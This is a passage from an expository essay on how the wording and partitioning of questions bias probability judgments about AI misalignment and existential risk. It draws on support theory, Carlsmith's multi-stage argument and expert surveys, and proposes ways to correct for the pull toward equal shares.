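For the yes/no question, the count ratio is 1 and has no effect. The evidence alone gives odds of 0.25 to the power 0.6, or about 0.435, which is a probability of 0.30. With four misaligned cells and one aligned cell, the count ratio multiplies the odds by 4 to the power 0.4, or about 1.74, which raises the odds to 0.76 and the probability to 0.43. The table compares the two formulas, with λ = 0.4 and support of 0.2 throughout.

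| Misaligned cells | Aligned cells | Linear formula | Odds formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 39 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The row with 39 misaligned cells is the earlier check that splits one kind of schemer by calendar day. This pointless split adds 3 points to the total under the linear formula and 14 under the odds formula.

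Under the odds formula, dividing misalignment into enough cells can bring the credence of any judge with λ above 0 arbitrarily close to 1, because any positive power of the ratio of misaligned to aligned cells can grow without bound. Dividing alignment finely enough can likewise bring it arbitrarily close to 0. Reaching 0.9 in this example, however, takes roughly 1,900 misaligned cells against one aligned cell, more than anyone would put in a questionnaire. A theorist who counts possible goals can easily reach such numbers, but someone who reasons that way has usually chosen equal shares deliberately.

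### Support theory and separate questions

The odds formula is a refinement of an older account, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, introduced to explain why different descriptions of one event lead to different judgments. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description H has a support value s(H), a number that represents the strength of the evidence for it, and the judged probability that H is true rather than an alternative A is

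s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

The support values need not obey the rules of probability. In particular, the theory allows a description that names the parts of an event to have more support than one that names only the whole:

s(M) ≤ s(M1 or M2) ≤ s(M1) + s(M2).

The explanation involves both memory and attention. Someone who hears "misaligned" may not think of kludges until a question names them. A kind of misalignment they already had in mind may also carry more weight once the question mentions it. The theory therefore predicts that naming kinds of misalignment raises the judged probability of misalignment and naming kinds of alignment lowers it. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports the same pattern outside probability judgments, finding that breaking a description into its components raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions.

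When a judge considers only an event and its opposite, the formula makes the two probabilities sum to 1, a property called binary complementarity. When a judge considers three or more parts one at a time, the sum tends to be too high, a pattern called subadditivity. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 percent. Other participants gave 18 percent for cancer, 22 percent for heart attack and 33 percent for other natural causes. These three categories together include all natural causes, but their probabilities sum to 73 percent. The engineer's answers showed a milder form of subadditivity.

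Under the linear formula, the effect can be large for AI outcomes. Suppose a researcher asks a separate yes/no question about each of the four kinds in the earlier table of support, whose values were 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Each question has its own two-cell partition, such as "schemer" and "not a schemer", so each answer includes an equal-share term of 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. The four answers are 0.248, 0.236, 0.224 and 0.212, which sum to 0.92. The same judge answers 0.32 when asked only whether the system is misaligned.

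The gap of 0.60 consists of three extra copies of 0.2. In general, the answers to k separate questions add up to (k − 1) × λ/2 more than the answer about the whole. The causes of death fit this formula if λ was 0.15 for every question. The sum can exceed 1. For example, the answers to nine separate questions about nine misaligned kinds would total 1.92. The ceiling of 0.52 applies only when the judge distributes probability over one list.

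Dividing all the answers by their sum makes them coherent but doesn't remove the extra equal shares. A fifth question, about "aligned", gets an answer of 0.68 and brings the sum to 1.60. Rescaling then gives "misaligned" 0.92/1.60 = 0.575, which is higher than the judge would have said on any single list.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derive the same yes/no formula without assuming that anyone leans toward equal shares. In their account, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting remembered episodes in which it occurred, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is the share of true cases read correctly plus the share of other cases read wrongly:

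P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = d + (1 − 2d)P.

This is the linear formula for a two-cell list, with λ = 2d. Random errors raise estimates for rare events, because there are more non-occurrences than occurrences to misread. Separate estimates of k parts add up to (k − 1)d more than the estimate of the whole, so with d = 0.2 the four kinds of misalignment again give an excess of 0.60. Someone can therefore show subadditivity without preferring equal shares. The account suits weather or car faults better than advanced AI, because nobody has memories of superhuman systems to count.

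The odds formula has a derivation too. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, models a person who wants to report something close to their real beliefs but also wants to stay noncommittal. The model measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. It measures noncommitment by entropy, which is highest when all cells have equal probability. With λ as the weight on entropy, the person chooses reported probabilities p to minimise

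(1 − λ) × (divergence of p from real beliefs) − λ × (entropy of p).

If b is the real belief in a cell and p is the reported probability, the quantity to minimise simplifies to the sum over all cells of p × (log p − (1 − λ) log b). Because the reported probabilities must sum to 1, the minimum occurs where log p − (1 − λ) log b is the same in every cell. Each reported probability is therefore proportional to b^(1 − λ). As Suleymanov notes, this makes the rule a special case of support theory in which the support value of each event is the belief raised to the power 1 − λ.

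If every misaligned cell has the same support, this power rule gives the same total as the odds formula, which is 0.43 for four cells with 0.05 each. With the unequal supports above, the power rule gives 0.42. The two differ more when a list includes a kind with almost no support. Adding a fifth misaligned kind with a support of 0.0001 raises the total by about 2 percentage points under the odds formula, which counts it as a full cell, by about 1 point under the linear formula, and by less than 0.2 points under the power rule.

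### What would tell the formulas apart

Most experiments use lists of two to ten cells, and at those lengths the two main formulas differ by at most 3 points in the examples above. This is too small to detect when individual answers vary as much as they did in the wording experiments. Longer lists would make the difference larger, because the linear total levels off near 0.52 while the odds total keeps rising. An experimenter could show different groups 1, 9, 39 and 99 misaligned cells against one aligned cell, but respondents facing 100 cells might skim, which would make the result less clear.

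Questions about very unlikely events are a cleaner test. For an event with support of 0.01, the linear formula with λ = 0.4 gives a yes/no answer of 0.21, and the odds formula gives 0.06. The linear formula never gives a yes/no answer below λ/2, however unlikely the event. People do sometimes answer 1 percent, which under the linear formula requires a λ of 0.02 or less for that question.

Asking separately about each kind of misalignment takes only a few short questions. The odds formula predicts answers of 0.19, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.09 for the four kinds, which sum to 0.57, compared with 0.30 for misalignment as a whole. The linear formula predicts a sum of 0.92, compared with 0.32 for the whole. Both formulas predict subadditivity, where the answers for the parts sum to more than the answer for the whole. In the linear formula each additional part adds the same surplus, while in the odds formula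 rarer parts add less. Asking about narrower and narrower kinds of schemer would show whether the answers level off near a floor, as the linear formula predicts, or keep falling, as the odds formula predicts.

Either formula might fail because λ does not stay constant. Suleymanov fitted the power rule to an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues (2017), in which people judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. Different lists divided the possible results differently, and the true probabilities were known. For 308 students at the University of California, Berkeley, one λ of about 0.31 fitted the answers best overall. For 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh it was about 0.77. Separate fits for each list of the students' answers gave these values, converted so that λ is the weight on equal shares:

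| Cells on the list | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|
| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 0.18 |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | −1.17 |
| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.95 |
| One given number of heads, or not | 0.30 |

The students gave nearly equal shares on the three-cell list. On the five-cell list, λ was negative, meaning their answers were further from equal shares than the true probabilities were. Those true probabilities are all between 17 and 25 percent, already close to equal, so modest overconfidence about five heads is enough to make λ strongly negative. The one-λ version of the rule still fitted the five-cell list worse than the true probabilities did, and the three-cell list worse than equal shares did.

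Suleymanov suggests that people are more confident about some ways of dividing the possibilities than others. An AI researcher could easily have a settled view about whether a system is misaligned but only vague ideas about which kind of misalignment is likely. Suppose the researcher's λ is 0.2 on the yes/no question but 0.5 on the ten-cell list. With support of 0.2, the linear formula gives 0.26 and 0.55. The gap of 0.29 is larger than either value of λ would allow if it were constant, so the rule that a list moves the total by at most λ depends on λ being the same for every list.

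### Splitting the other side, and hiding kinds in the catch-all

The ten-cell list had a single aligned cell because the work behind it is about ways that training can fail. Someone could divide the aligned side just as finely. Under the definition used here, aligned systems include those with no unwanted goals, those slightly too fond of green tea, those with no lasting goals, and those that have a strong unwanted goal but would never defy an instruction for its sake. A list with nine such cells and one cell for "misaligned" lowers the judged total to 0.16. Tversky and Koehler found the corresponding effect in experiments, where unpacking the alternative hypothesis lowered the judged probability of the main one.

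Splitting both sides equally doesn't solve the problem. Five misaligned cells and five aligned ones give 0.32, the same as the yes/no question, because half the cells are still misaligned. The judge's credence is therefore still 12 points above the support.

The total can also drop when a list names fewer kinds of misalignment and leaves the rest in the catch-all. Suppose a list has three cells: seekers, any other unwanted goal, and aligned. The support for "any other unwanted goal" should be 0.12, the sum of the support for the three kinds it replaces. If it is, the linear formula gives "misaligned" a total of 0.39, down from 0.44 when the list named all four kinds, because misalignment now takes up two of three cells instead of four of five.

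But the engineer may neglect the catch-all, as even the mechanics did in the fault-tree experiments. If the engineer thinks of only half of what belongs in "any other unwanted goal", the catch-all's support falls to 0.06. After rescaling so that the supports sum to 1, "misaligned" has support of 0.15 and a judged total of 0.36.

In the original experiments, every branch was a reason for the car not to start, so the probability of omitted faults went to other faults and the chance of a breakdown never changed. In a list of AI outcomes that includes "aligned", most of the probability of omitted outcomes goes to "aligned", because it has most of the remaining support.

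### When naming examples makes an event less likely

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming atypical examples of an event lowered its judged probability, while naming typical ones had no effect. They compared questions about a category, such as whether a businessman does business with a European country, with questions that named some members and then added "or some other European country". The drop contradicts support theory, which holds that naming examples of an event cannot reduce the support for it.

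Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) measured the size of the effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. They asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge how likely events were after reading short descriptions. One description was of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hated tarantulas "or some other types of pets", or horses "or some other types of pets". Every version added "as opposed to loving all pets", so the alternative was the same for everyone.

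| What the question named | Mean judgment |
|---|---|
| No examples | 56.2 |
| A typical example | 57.3 |
| An atypical example | 44.6 |

Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included either the typical or the atypical example, then answered the version of the question that gave no examples. They averaged 55.1 and 55.0, respectively. Having horses in mind made no difference, so the drop came from seeing horses in the question itself.

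These researchers favour the explanation that people understand a category through its typical members. A student asked about pets that Sarah might hate already thinks of tarantulas, so naming them adds nothing. Naming horses replaces a better example with a poor one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that support theory could accommodate this if people sometimes average the support of the examples they consider instead of adding it up. An unlikely example would then lower the average, although it could never lower a sum.

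An AI survey could easily make this mistake. One version might ask "What is the probability that the system is misaligned?" and another "What is the probability that the system wants above all to make paperclips, or has some other unwanted goal?" The second question covers the same possibilities, and neither formula can give a lower answer for it, because both treat the examples as additional cells. But someone who pictures a paperclip maker instead of a reward seeker may give a lower number. For the same reason, a sceptic might be less worried after reading a list of exotic AI goals.

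The choice of examples affects people's answers even when each example is equally typical. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One question asked whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month, and another version listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Questions with the varied examples got higher answers overall. This may be because varied examples bring more of the category to mind, or because a list of eastern European cities makes people think the question is only about eastern Europe. If the result carries over to AI misalignment, naming three sorts of schemer before "or some other unwanted goal" would produce a lower total than naming a schemer, a kludge and a pursuer of a bad target.

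Listing subcases can also make an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report that this often happened in their six studies, especially when people could already call the details to mind easily. They attribute this to complexity, arguing that an event feels less likely when its description is cumbersome. AI safety researchers already know the standard kinds of misaligned system, so a list would remind them of little, and this opposing effect could be relatively strong for them.

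These results limit how confidently anyone can predict from a list's length whether it will raise or lower the total. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, even found conditions in which the probabilities people assign to the parts of a complete partition sum to less than 1. Adding cells raises the total most reliably when the judge must assign a probability to each one, as in the decision-analysis experiments, and least reliably when the list appears only as examples inside a single question.

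### Splitting a path into stages

An analyst can also divide up the route to an outcome, listing steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. A well-known example is Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Thorstad sets out its six premises, all of which concern the period up to 2070:

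1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

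The probability that all six are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a judge's support for each premise, given the earlier ones, is 0.8. The product is 0.8⁶, or 0.26. But each premise is a yes/no question with an ignorance prior of 1/2, so a judge with λ = 0.4 reports 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 for each, and the product falls to 0.68⁶, or 0.10.

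If the researcher had asked one yes/no question about the whole chain, the same judge would have answered 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.26, or 0.36. The single question errs upward and the six-stage version errs downward. Dividing the same chain into different numbers of equally likely steps gives these totals:

| Number of stages | Judged probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
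| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.03 |

As the steps become shorter and more numerous, the support for each approaches 1, but the judge never reports more than 0.8 for any step, so the product shrinks toward 0. The odds formula also takes the product toward 0, but more slowly, and gives 0.11 for six stages.

Stages can also make a bad outcome look more likely if they describe the path to safety. Suppose six safeguards must all work, and the judge's support for each is 0.95, given that the earlier ones worked. The support is then 0.74 for safety and 0.26 for failure. But if the judge reports 0.77 for each safeguard, the product is only 0.21, which leaves a 0.79 probability of failure.

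In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each conditional on the premises before it. They multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. This estimate is for catastrophe, so it can consistently be much lower than an estimate for misalignment.

The pull toward 1/2 lowers the product of these figures less than it lowers the product of six premises at 0.8. Two of the figures are below one half, where the pull raises the answer. If all six were a judge's support values and λ were 0.4, the judge would report a product of 3.5 percent instead of 5.1 percent. That is a reduction of about a third, compared with more than 60 percent in the example with 0.8. Under the linear formula, no one with a λ above 0.1 could have answered 95 percent to a yes/no question, so Carlsmith was not relying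 heavily on equal shares for at least the last premise.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and multiplied them to get about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply stages tend to choose middling probabilities when some should be close to 1, fail to update later probabilities on the earlier stages having happened, and overlook other possible routes to the same outcome.

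Failing to update on earlier steps can distort the total as much as the middling numbers do. Suppose one step has a probability of 0.5, and a second step, which can happen only if the first does, has an overall probability of 0.4. Given the first step, the second has a probability of 0.8, so the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Someone who multiplies the two overall probabilities gets 0.2. This mistake is a particular risk with the AI argument, because to answer the later questions a judge has to imagine a world unlike the present one, in which companies have built powerful agents and found alignment much harder than misalignment.

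The method has good defenses. Multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability theory, and some long chains of events really are unlikely. Silver's 2 percent may have been too low, but one surprising nomination can't establish that, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Estimating the whole chain at once, without stages, leads to the opposite error, as the 0.36 shows. People can also use the label to dismiss any low estimate without saying which of its factors is wrong. Carlsmith's version makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so an objector has to argue that a particular figure is too low given those premises.

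These replies don't answer Yudkowsky's point about other routes. The six premises describe one way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and their product leaves out any catastrophe that skips one of them, such as one that people cause by misusing an obedient system. Even if all six factors were judged perfectly, the product would be a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI.

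## How experts are asked about AI risk, and how to ask better

Most published figures for expert opinion on AI risk come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 the team contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. They also assigned different versions of the same question at random, so a difference between the answers to two versions reflects either the wording or chance. The team ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* in which AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defends its methods still listed the results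 as "coming soon".

### Four questions about one catastrophe

Three versions of one question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or time frame they specified. A fourth figure comes from a question that asked all respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
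|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing the disaster | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because human extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction. But the narrower event has the higher mean and median. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, had the same pattern, with means of 20.5 percent for the narrower event and 15.7 percent for the broader one, and medians of 10 and 5 percent.

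The group's answers violate additivity, but this isn't partition dependence. Both questions offer two possibilities, the disaster happens or it doesn't, so the ignorance prior is 1/2 for each. With equal priors, both formulas from the previous section give the lower probability to the event with less support.

The more likely explanation is that the words "human inability to control" bring a specific story to mind, as support theory predicts when a question names one part of an event. Two other possible explanations don't involve a reasoning error. Respondents may have taken the question to ask how likely disaster is if humans can't control advanced AI. The event may also have sounded partly true by definition, since losing control of powerful machines is already close to disempowerment. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. No respondent gave contradictory answers, because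 nobody saw more than one version of the question.

### Five outcomes against two

The five-outcome question is a better test for a pull toward equal shares. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and rate how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. The options were "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". An equal share for "extremely bad" is 1/5, compared with 1/2 for extinction in a yes/no question, so the pull should make the five-outcome answer lower. It was 9.0 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the yes/no question.

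If both questions concern the same event, the linear formula turns the two means into an estimate of λ, the weight on equal shares:

0.162 = λ × 1/2 + (1 − λ) × S
0.090 = λ × 1/5 + (1 − λ) × S

Subtracting gives 0.072 = 0.3λ, so λ is 0.24 and the support S is about 5.5 percent. This value of λ is plausible, and somewhat higher than the weight for Sunday's temperature in the 2025 replication.

There are good reasons to distrust this estimate of λ, though. The two questions don't describe quite the same event, since one assumes that human-level machines arrive and the other does not. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad". The medians don't fit the estimate either, since at least half of the respondents gave extinction 5 percent or less, which under the linear formula requires a λ of at most 0.10 for each of them. A minority who answered near 50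 percent could have produced the whole gap in means. The estimate is also unstable. In 2022 the means were 14 percent for "extremely bad" and 15.7 percent for extinction, which gives a λ of about 0.06, although only 149 people answered that version of the extinction question.

The order of the questions may have hidden part of the effect. AI Impacts explains that the extinction question came at the end of the survey, after the five-outcome question. Someone who has recently typed 5 percent for "extremely bad" can easily recall that number. Carryover from earlier answers, the bias that Prava and colleagues modelled, would bring the two answers closer together and make λ look smaller than it is.

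The answers to the five-outcome question are hard to interpret on their own. Grace and colleagues break them down by workplace, region and how much respondents had thought about the subject. In all seven groups, the median for "more or less neutral" was 20 percent, an equal share among five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent. Researchers may believe there is a one-in-five chance of a neutral outcome, or they may write 20 percent when they have no opinion. We could distinguish these explanations only by also asking the question with a different number of outcomes.

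None of the reported questions had respondents divide probability among kinds of misaligned system. The closest question covered eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median rating fell below "even chance". But respondents rated each trait separately on a five-option verbal scale, and one system can have several of the traits, so the ratings don't have to sum to a fixed total. They are little evidence of how listing kinds of misaligned system would affect the total probability people give to misalignment.

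The survey contains an accidental experiment on reminders. Before reaching the five-outcome question, about half of the respondents rated their concern about eleven AI scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. If thinking through particular harms raises the estimate for "extremely bad", this half should have given higher estimates than the rest. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could check. Since both halves saw the same five outcomes, a difference would be evidence for availability rather than for a pull toward equal shares.

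### When the format of the answer changes the answer

The survey's largest wording effect was on forecast dates. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 when the question was about machines that can do every task, and by 2116 when it was about machines that can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as a framing effect that limits what expert surveys can show. Respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Going through hard cases one by one may have made full automation seem further off, although Grace and colleagues note other differences between the two sets of questions and do not claim to know the cause.

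A smaller effect on dates helps show the limits of the pull toward equal shares. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the probability of human-level machines to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the probability that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. These three dates divide the future into four periods, and giving each an equal share would put the 50 percent point at 20 years. The first group's 50 percent point was 17 years away, so a pull toward equal shares should have placed the second group's between 17 and 20 years away, but it was 34. Something else made people cautious about assigning probability to early dates.

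Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. Others first read examples of odds, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 1 in 30 million.

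Equal shares can't explain this gap, because the list of possibilities was the same in both formats. Under the linear formula, an answer of 1 in 30 million to a yes/no question would also require λ to be at most 1 in 15 million. The format and examples changed the range of numbers that seemed natural. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number between 0 and 100, while the examples led people to think in thousands and millions. Because the examples and the "1 in X" format came together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

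AI Impacts argues that the 5 percent AI researchers gave probably isn't an artefact of the same kind. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10 percent, which can't all be the result of rounding. These are good replies to the idea that people were rounding up tiny beliefs, but weaker ones to the possibility that many respondents had no particular number in mind and picked one that looked small on the scale in front of them. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about AI risk because they were already worried about it.

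The institute's own researchers partly agree with both sides. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of them says the size of the effect surprised the team. The researcher expects it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views beforehand, and among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, another post from the institute, gives a reason for the instability. People mostly treat a tiny probability as zero, but once a question makes them think about it, they treat it as much larger than it is. If so, neither the percentage nor the odds can be taken as the respondent's real belief.

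Estimates of AI risk can depend as much on who answers as on how they answer. Grace and colleagues report that in the institute's forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. In a 2025 survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than 10 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes, about twice the share among the 2023 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the extinction question with an audience at Harvard University and got a mean of 50.5 percent. That audience chose to attend, ticked ranges instead of typing numbers, and read a slightly different question more than two years later. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the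 answer format.

In the decision-analysis experiments, people with more domain knowledge were less drawn to equal shares, but for questions about misalignment, knowledge of machine learning may not be the relevant kind. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Someone who has never considered the difference between a reward seeker and a schemer has little basis for giving them unequal probabilities.

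A 2025 expert panel shows how a list of scenarios can affect a forecast unnoticed. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance to slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between. A reader disputed this interpretation of the responses, and the wording later changed, but the list of scenarios matters too. It pulls the estimate for rapid progress toward 33 percent, an equal share of three scenarios, whereas a yes/no question would pull it toward 50 percent.

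### Subtracting the pull

These surveys can show that wording matters, but they can't recover what a respondent would have said without its influence. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a method that can, if the linear formula is right. In that formula, every yes/no question adds the same amount to the answer, so subtracting one answer from another cancels that amount.

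Take the judge from the earlier examples, with λ = 0.4 and support of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 for the four kinds of misaligned system. When asked whether the system is of kind M1 (a seeker of reward, reinforcement or influence), the judge says 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.248. When asked whether it is of kind M1 or M2, where M2 covers bad targets, stray proxies and kludges, the judge says 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.284. Both answers contain the same 0.2 from equal shares, so the difference between them is 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, the support for M2 scaled down by 1 − λ.

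The judge's λ is unknown at this point, but the differences for all the cells reveal it. Support adds up to 1 over the whole list, so the differences must add up to 1 − λ. Six yes/no questions are enough for the five-cell list:

| Cell | Subtraction | Difference | Difference ÷ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | (M1 or M2) − M2 = 0.284 − 0.236 | 0.048 | 0.08 |
| M2 | (M1 or M2) − M1 = 0.284 − 0.248 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
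| M3: schemers | (M1, M2 or M3) − (M1 or M2) = 0.308 − 0.284 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| M4: any other unwanted goal | Misaligned − (M1, M2 or M3) = 0.320 − 0.308 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Aligned | (Aligned or M1) − M1 = 0.728 − 0.248 | 0.480 | 0.80 |
| Sum | | 0.600 | 1.00 |

The last column reproduces the judge's support exactly, and the total for "misaligned" is 0.20 instead of 0.32. The property is called "interior" because it holds only between the two extremes. The judge gives an impossible event 0, not 0.2, and a certain event 1, not 0.8. The pull therefore appears as a jump of λ/2 at each end, and the two jumps make up the 0.4 missing from the sum.

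If only the total probability of misalignment matters, three questions are enough. The judge gives 0.248 to M1, 0.272 to "M2, M3 or M4" and 0.320 to "misaligned". The first two sum to 0.520, which exceeds the third by 0.200. This excess equals λ/2, so λ is 0.4. Subtracting 0.200 from 0.320 and dividing by 1 − λ, or 0.6, gives a corrected total of 0.20.

The method's inventors describe the evidence for it as preliminary, and because it relies on subtraction, it magnifies small errors. If the judge rounds every answer to the nearest 5 percent, as many people do, the six answers become 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.75. The recovered total for "misaligned" is then 0.17, which is tolerable, but schemers and other unwanted goals have no support. The three-question version is also sensitive to error. If the judge's answer for M1 is 10 percentage points too high and the others are unchanged,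 the recovered total falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

λ also has to be the same for every question. If the judge leans a little less on equal shares when considering two kinds together, with a λ of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the answer to "M1 or M2" is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.248. That equals the answer for M1 alone, so the method concludes that M2 has no support. Suleymanov's separate fits for different lists, described earlier, suggest that weights can vary by much more than this.

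The wording must keep the judge thinking in two cells. Someone who reads "M1 or M2" while picturing the full list of five may start from 2/5 instead of 1/2, as many people did in the question about weekdays. Each added cell then contributes an equal share of 0.08, and the difference for M2 becomes 0.116. All five differences would sum to 1, as they would for a judge who ignored the list, so a sum of 1 doesn't prove that the list doesn't influence the judge.

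Finally, the linear formula may be wrong. If the odds formula describes the judge better, the same six questions give a total of 0.26 for "misaligned", which is closer to the support than the uncorrected answer of 0.30 but still too high. An analyst can check this by comparing how much M2 adds to the answer when it joins M1 and when it joins "aligned". Under the linear formula, it adds 0.036 in both cases. Under the odds formula, it adds 0.064 when it joins M1 and 0.051 when it joins "aligned". People's answers may be too noisy to show which formula fits, however.

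### Asking with more than one list

An analyst can also estimate the pull by changing the list. Suppose the judge gives "misaligned" 0.32 on the yes/no question and 0.44 in total on the list of four misaligned kinds and one aligned kind. The total rose by 0.12, while the misaligned share of the cells rose by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. Dividing 0.12 by 0.3 gives λ = 0.4, and the linear formula then gives a support of 0.2.

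Averaging the two answers gives 0.38, which is further from the support than the yes/no answer alone. Both lists raise the judge's answer, so they raise the average too. The analyst needs at least one list that lowers the answer, such as one misaligned cell and nine aligned cells, which gives 0.16.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that ranges also depend on the list, but that some people widened their range to cover both when the list conflicted with the correct way of dividing the possibilities. A judge who did this with 0.32 and 0.44 would still miss the support of 0.2. With the third list added, the range would run from 0.16 to 0.44 and include 0.2.

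The main difficulty is that a judge who answers twice may remember the first answer. If the judge says 0.32 on the yes/no question and then makes the longer list add up to 0.32 as well, the calculation gives λ = 0 and a support of 0.32. The judge then looks unbiased, though the answers match only because the judge kept them consistent. Analysts can reduce this problem by separating the questions, or by showing the judge both answers and asking which one to keep, which at least makes the conflict visible.

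Another approach is to choose the list of alternatives based on the decision that the credences will inform. *How many alternatives?*, a survey of strategies for handling partition dependence, considers how a rational agent's preferences might determine the choice of partition. Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a system and would hold it back for any kind of misalignment. The list then needs only two options, aligned and misaligned, because finer distinctions wouldn't change the choice. If schemers call for different safeguards because they pass ordinary tests, they should be listed separately. This gives a reason for using one list over another, but the chosen list will still influence experts' credences.

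Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably remove partition dependence either. Research on prediction markets, where people lose money when they are wrong, found partition dependence in all four datasets it examined, according to a summary in The Journalist's Resource. Prices for economic indicators leaned toward equal probabilities across the events on offer, and long shots in horse races looked more likely to win when fewer horses ran. A prediction market on the goals of AI systems would have a further problem, because traders may never learn which goal a system had.

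### Settling the total before the parts

Asking for the total probability first is a simple way to keep the length of the list from affecting it. The analyst defines "misaligned", asks for its probability, and only then asks how that probability divides among the kinds. *Conditional trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study with 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters, used this order. Participants first forecast the probability of AI-related extinction by 2100, then identified earlier events that would be indicators of it.

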